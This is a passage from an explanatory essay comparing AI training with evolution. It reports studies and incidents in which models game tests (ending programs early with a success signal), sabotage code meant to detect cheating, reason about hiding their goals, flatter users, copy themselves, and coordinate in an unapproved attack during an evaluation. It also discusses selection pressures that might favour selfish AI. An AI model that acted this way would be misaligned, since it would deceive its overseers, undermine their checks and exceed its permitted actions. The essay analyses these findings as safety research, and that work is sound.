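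Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for a network to find them anywhere. The maze networks needed more variety, and kept using location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. Developers can add varied examples to training, whereas evolution could never have prepared Stone Age humans for contraception by exposing them to it. But developers have to think of the examples first, and it is much harder to foresee how an advanced system's situations will differ from its training than to foresee that a coin might move.

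### When cheating spreads

More recent evidence comes from large language models. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either by adding invented documents to its training or by putting instructions in the prompt. One trick was to end a program early with a success signal, so the tests never ran. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks where cheating would work.

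The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts. When they asked it a simple question about its goals, half of its replies included reasoning about how to hide them while appearing well-behaved.

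Ordinary safety training on chatbot-style conversations made the model behave well in conversation but not on many longer tasks where it acted by itself. Three things worked better: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied (much as in the coin example), and inoculation prompting, in which the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

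The experiment strongly supports the argument's conclusion, because training for test results produced a model with tendencies its developers would never have chosen. But it gives little support to the third premise. If the reward alone had shaped the model, inoculation should have made no difference, since the model got the same rewards for the same tricks with or without it. A better explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat when it is forbidden tend to do other bad things, and that rewarding forbidden cheating strengthened the whole pattern. Natural selection has no similar process. This explanation is closer to Pope's view that values depend on how a learner interprets its experience.

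The percentages are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use, because the researchers had taught the model how to cheat and picked tasks where cheating was rewarded. The more informative findings are that the misbehaviour arose from real training tasks and that a standard remedy appeared to work in one setting but failed in another.

### Findings from 2026

Bad behaviour can also spread without reinforcement learning. In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, after an earlier release, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, including that AI should enslave people. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a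 computer security class. Since the code was the same, the apparent intention behind it must have made the difference.

This is partly encouraging, since if bad habits spread because a model treats them as signs of a character, good habits might spread too. But the remedies may be weaker than they look. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide this kind of misbehaviour, so that it appears only when certain features of a situation trigger it. In February 2026, Maxime Riché and a co-author raised a related doubt about inoculation prompting. A model might learn to behave badly only when its instructions resemble those it saw in training. It would then do well on tests that lack those instructions but still have the tendency. Hubinger and colleagues' red doors pose the same problem, because good behaviour under test could have more than one cause.

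Two other results from 2026 fit the human analogy badly. In the first, Højmark and colleagues found that o3 followed its grader's preferences more closely as training went on, whereas people never came to pursue reproductive success, which is what selection was measuring. If training can produce a system that aims at its score, the human case is a misleading guide to which failure to expect, though this failure is also worrying.

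The other result concerns whether failures have any goal behind them. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues gave models the same tasks many times and divided their errors into two parts. Bias is the part that is the same every time, as it would be if a model were steadily pursuing the wrong thing. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. They measured incoherence as

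variance/(bias² + variance)

so a model with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3 has an incoherence of 0.75. Across the tasks and models they tested, the errors became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. The effect of a model's size varied between experiments.

This counts against the strong version of the warning, that a capable system will pursue its strange aims consistently. An incoherent system can still do serious damage, but the damage would resemble an industrial accident. However, the tasks weren't designed to tempt a model that has a hidden goal to act on it, and a model that usually blunders on hard problems might still consistently pursue the few goals it has.

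## Would evolutionary pressure make AI caring or selfish?

Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and in doing so gave them love for their children and some concern for strangers. A few researchers hope to give AI something like that concern. Others expect evolution to work against this, because AI systems that compete for customers and computing power might undergo natural selection themselves, and natural selection often favours selfish behaviour.

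### When helping others pays

A gene that makes an animal help others to its own detriment should normally die out, because animals that accept help without giving any leave more offspring. Hamilton's rule describes one exception, when the recipients' relatedness to the helper (*r*) times their gain (*b*) is greater than the helper's loss (*c*).

Suppose a ground squirrel sees a hawk and can give an alarm call. Calling draws the hawk's attention, which lowers the caller's expected number of pups by 0.3, but it raises that of each of four neighbours by 0.2, for a total benefit *b* of 0.8. If the neighbours are full sisters, their relatedness *r* to the caller is one half, so *rb* is 0.4. This is more than the 0.3 the caller loses, so a gene for calling spreads, because the sisters often carry it too. If they are half-sisters, *rb* is only 0.2 and the gene dies out. In the 1970s, the biologist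 Paul Sherman found that female Belding's ground squirrels called more often when they had close relatives nearby.

Unrelated animals can also gain by helping each other if the help is returned. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for hungry members of their group, who may do the same for them on another night. If a partner returns help and stops helping those who cheat, helping benefits the helper when *wb* is greater than *c*, where *w* is the chance of meeting again. If a donor loses 1 by giving a meal that is worth 3 to a starving bat, the meal is worth giving when *w* is above one third. Reputation works similarly, with *w* replaced by the chance that others know how an individual has behaved.

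### How parents come to care

A parent and child have a relatedness of one half, so selection favours care that gives the child more than twice what the parent loses. Parents can provide this care without calculating the gains and losses. In mammals, for example, hormones prepare the brain to respond to the smell, sight and cries of the young.

A female rat that has never given birth usually avoids pups. During pregnancy, oestrogen and prolactin act on part of the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, and labour releases another hormone, oxytocin. In 1979, Cort Pedersen and Arthur Prange injected oxytocin into the brains of virgin female rats, and some began caring for pups within hours. Virgin male mice normally attack pups, but they groomed them when Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues used light to switch on particular hypothalamus cells in 2014.

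Hormones explain only part of parental care. Even virgin rats often start to care for pups after living with them for about a week, and people become devoted to adopted children. In 2023, researchers reported that prairie voles without working oxytocin receptors still formed pairs and looked after their young. Parental care also has limits, as the high rate of infanticide among the Ayoreo shows.

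### Proposals to copy the result

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should try to give AI something like maternal instincts. His reason was that a baby and its mother were the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He admitted he didn't know how to do this technically.

A baby's control over its mother is better evidence that such control is possible than that engineers can create it. A baby's cry works because millions of years of selection shaped the mother's brain to respond to it. A mother also decides most things for her child, which is acceptable because the child will grow up. People looked after by a superintelligent AI might never become independent.

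Steven Byrnes is trying to find out how the brain produces social feelings, so that engineers could build something similar into future AI that learns the way he thinks brains do. He distinguishes parts of the brain that learn almost everything, such as the cortex, from parts that the genome largely specifies, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. These innate parts supply the rewards, and they somehow have to react to a friend's pain. But the brain has to learn who its friends are, and the genome can't specify in advance which cells will represent them.

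Byrnes proposed a tentative solution in 2024. Innate detectors respond to faces and voices, and the brain learns to predict these responses, so thinking about a person produces a similar signal. The brain also learns to predict its own pain, and some of those predictions become active when we imagine someone else's pain. If both signals arrive together, innate circuits could produce a negative reward. Byrnes thinks that similar circuits make people enjoy a rival's misfortune, so an engineer would have to copy them selectively. He guesses, with low confidence, that a fairly complete description of the human hypothalamus would take a few thousand lines of code. He also accepts that there may be no reward system that makes AI safe.

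The psychologist Geoffrey Miller compares people trying to direct a superintelligence with genes, which are slow and can't perceive anything, yet build brains that mostly serve the genes' reproduction. Animals have separate drives for finding food, choosing mates, avoiding infection and caring for young, so he suggests solving AI safety in separate parts. In his view, a household robot might need something like the instincts of relatives who help raise a child, while an AI that shares electricity with people might need something like the instincts behind food sharing.

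Miller also finds the comparison discouraging, because evolution reached these results through an enormous number of failures. Byrnes replies that the failures are little evidence that the problem is hard, since evolution solves easy problems by trial and error too. The reply is sound, but by the same reasoning, evolution's success is no evidence that engineers will find the problem easy.

### Simulated societies

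Instead of designing care directly, researchers could put artificial agents in a world where cooperation pays. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, give each agent a list of made-up genes and the reward

rᵢ* = rᵢ + Σ h(gᵢ, gⱼ) rⱼ

where rᵢ is the agent's own payoff, the sum covers the other agents, and h is the share of genes that two agents have in common.

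Suppose two agents can each give up 1 point to give the other 3. An agent that counts only its own points never helps, although both would be better off if both did. If they share three out of four genes and each weights the other's points by that fraction, helping changes an agent's reward by −1 + 0.75 × 3 = 1.25, so it should help whatever the other does.

Rosseau and colleagues tested this reward in two simple settings. In the first, 64 agents each played against every other agent. Each had a different combination of six two-valued genes. They could recognise individual opponents but couldn't see their genes. They learned to help those for whom *h* was greater than *c*/*b*, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Without the added reward, they never helped. In the second, agents couldn't tell opponents apart but mostly met members of their own community, who shared all their genes. Cooperation was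 more common when communities had fewer links to each other and when helping brought larger benefits.

Hamilton's rule follows directly from the reward, so these results mainly confirm that the agents learned what the researchers rewarded. No agent reproduced or died, so natural selection played no part. Like the reward that Abrantes and colleagues used, this one gives some value to helping strangers, who share half their genes on average.

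Rosseau and colleagues have only proposed the more ambitious part, which is to let agents eat, fight, reproduce and mutate in a video-game world with limited food. They expect an arms race of increasingly clever strategies. They also imagine agents making peace between two enemy types that are both related to their own. Even if this happened, the agents would have no reason to care about people, who have none of the made-up genes. A designer could assign people matching genes, but that would just be another way of rewarding the agents for helping people.

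Language models already have some social habits when such experiments begin. In December 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had groups of models play a game in which gifts doubled in value and players learned something about each other's past behaviour. The better-scoring half of each generation survived, and new players saw the survivors' strategies. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated much more than groups of GPT-4o did. Because the selection rule was the same for both, this suggests that earlier training mattered at least as much as the simulated society.

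Cooperation in a simulation may also be fragile. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* points out that cooperation that is stable against one set of strategies can break down when a mutation produces a strategy outside that set. Rosseau and colleagues' agents could only help or refuse, while a real AI agent could also lie about having helped.

### Would synthetic tribes produce kindness?

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training AI in imitation hunter-gatherer bands would not reliably produce human kindness. They doubt that evolution would produce it again if it restarted from something like a jellyfish. Biologists are still guessing at what caused human kindness, so anyone who built a synthetic tribe would probably leave out something important. Most animals aren't kind in the human way. For example, male lions often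 kill cubs fathered by other males.

One argument that AI is less likely than humans to develop real care is based on the small size of the genome. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and they had to look honest before they were clever enough to know when they could safely lie. The genome was too small to encode how to deceive in every situation, so genes that made them real friends to others were a simple solution. A model trained by gradient descent can store far more patterns, including many for seeming friendly in different situations, so real friendliness is less necessary.

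This is a plausible account of human honesty, though nobody has tested it. Engineers could impose a similar limit on a network, as Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues did when they compressed one network's wiring into a smaller network, but nobody knows whether that would favour honesty.

Another reply is that care for others doesn't depend on a uniquely human history. Birds, mammals, earwigs and some fish look after their young, and parental care evolved many times. Dogs became attached to humans without living through the conditions our ancestors did. But animals usually give parental care only to their own young, and dog breeders could see which dogs bit people.

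Pope's point that language models learn from human writing also applies here. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model can predict friendly words without being friendly, just as someone can predict what a drunk person will say without being drunk. They are right that prediction alone doesn't prove friendliness, but it doesn't rule it out either, so answering the question requires evidence from trained models.

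### Hendrycks's argument

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, by contrast, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between companies and between armies will act as natural selection on AI systems and favour selfish ones. He calls a system selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at others' expense, whether or not it intends to.

Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options and may earn more, so other companies copy it. An agent that a company's whole business depends on will also last longer than one that works separately, because it is harder for the company to switch off.

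The argument depends on AI meeting the three conditions for natural selection. The first is variation. Developers sell different models, which customers adapt to their own purposes, though copies of one model with the same instructions vary much less. The second is inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention. New systems reuse the code, data and methods of old ones, and he argues that this resemblance is enough, even if the systems don't reproduce. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* supports the general point with a simulation in which selection acts on units that persist but don't reproduce. The third condition is unequal success, and some AI systems clearly spread more than others.

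AI therefore meets the conditions, at least loosely, but so do cars and web browsers. The conditions establish that selection can happen, not which traits it will favour. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites but doesn't write out, separates the two questions:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here *z* is a trait, *w* is the number of copies a system leaves, and *z̄* and *w̄* are their averages. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term, in which E means an average, measures how much copies differ from their originals.

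Suppose that 20 out of 100 AI agents cut corners, so *z* is 1 for them and 0 for the rest. Each careful agent leaves one copy, and each corner-cutter leaves 1.5 because it seems more productive. The average is then 1.1 copies, and the covariance is 0.3 − 1.1 × 0.2 = 0.08. Dividing by 1.1 gives about 0.073, so the share of corner-cutters rises from 20 to 27.3 per cent. If developers notice and correct a third of the corner-cutting copies, the second term is −0.1/1.1, or about −0.091, and the share instead falls from 20 to 18.2 per cent.

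| Copies left by each corner-cutter | Share of those copies that developers correct | Corner-cutters in next generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | None | 27.3% |
| 1.5 | One third | 18.2% |
| 0.5 | None | 11.1% |

All three cases satisfy the conditions for natural selection, but corner-cutting becomes more common in only one. Whether Hendrycks is right therefore depends on what customers reward and what developers can detect.

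He offers some evidence that competition has made AI less safe. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue followed rules that people could inspect, while the neural networks that replaced such programs are more capable but much harder to understand. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that the resulting systems are more selfish.

### Why kinship and favours may not protect people

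Hendrycks also considers whether the mechanisms that made animals helpful could make AI helpful to people. He reverses Hamilton's rule, writing that the ratio of cost to benefit must be greater than relatedness, when it should be smaller. The mistake doesn't affect his conclusion. If people and AI systems have a relatedness of zero, kin selection can't favour an AI that makes sacrifices for people. But two copies of the same model are at least as similar as identical twins, so kin selection could favour cooperation between them.

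Reciprocity would work only while people had something to offer. If an AI loses 1 unit by helping a person and the person can return at most 0.5, the AI ends up worse off even if they are certain to meet again. Hendrycks compares this to how rarely people cooperate with ravens. He doesn't expect greater intelligence to solve the problem either, because an AI would have to discover moral truths and act on them, and those truths would have to be good for humans.

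These arguments apply best to a world in which AI systems can already manage without people. People currently supply the chips and electricity and decide which models to copy. As long as they do, pleasing them greatly helps an AI system spread, though deceiving them could help as much.

### Breeding or wild selection?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on human control. They accept that AI meets the minimal conditions for natural selection but say that dog breeding does too. Breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people, or stopped them breeding, so selection produced many obedient animals. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks shows that AI undergoes selection in the broad sense that includes breeding, then draws conclusions that follow only for blind selection in the wild.

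They add that AI engineers, unlike wild evolution, can foresee some of the effects of a change, make large jumps and borrow ideas from rivals. Because of this borrowing, AI systems don't have separate lines of descent as animals do. This is a good objection to treating AI like a wild species, but borrowing can also help a harmful technique spread faster.

Controlling how AI systems reproduce doesn't guarantee that they will be safe. Boudry and Friederich point out that people have bred dogs to fight, and that armies may select AI systems for lethality. Muir's hens show a less obvious danger, because breeders who wanted only eggs also got aggressive hens. Customers and companies can likewise select for selfish AI without anyone wanting it.

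In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The episode fits Hendrycks's prediction that competition will favour systems that only appear useful. It also fits the breeding comparison, because OpenAI noticed the problem and withdrew the update within days.

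Breeders can correct only the faults they see, and an AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide its faults. Boudry and Friederich find this argument close to circular, because an AI with a reason to hide its selfishness must already be selfish. But faults can become hidden without any motive. Ofria's simple programs evolved to stop copying themselves during his tests, although they were incapable of understanding that they were being tested. If tests remove only the faults they detect, other faults can become more common.

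### AI that evolves or copies itself

Both sides agree that AI would be far more dangerous if it escaped human control and reproduced on its own. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, April 2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what to select and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* reports their view that the ability to evolve towards greater complexity may matter more than human-level intelligence. Viruses, for example, do great harm without any intelligence.

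Such evolution could be much faster than ours. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, which announced the paper, notes that AI could pass on what it has learned and improve itself by design, instead of waiting for useful mutations. It might also be hard to stop. *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry's essay in Quillette, points out that people have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox.

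Evolution requires variation as well as copying. Most computer viruses don't evolve because they make perfect copies of themselves. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this ability didn't come from evolution, but argue that it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. They also argue that breeding AI systems could go wrong, because people can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

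In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that breeders succeeded for thousands of years without understanding genetics. He also denies that current models deceive people for their own benefit, because a released model's spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. This is too strong, since companies can train later models on users' reactions to earlier ones, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. He has a stronger case that a convincing lie isn't evidence of a drive to survive.

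Boudry also expects language models to wait until someone gives them a task. That describes chatbots better than recent agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined in. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked. The attack shows that agents can cooperate in ways their developers never approved, but the pursuit of a score explains it better than generations of selection for survival.

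Boudry and his critics agree that releasing self-replicating AI agents should be banned. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators need a measurable way to tell when a system has become able to evolve. Boudry doubts that anyone could predict which escaped systems would cause trouble and thinks people would need obedient AI to hunt them down.
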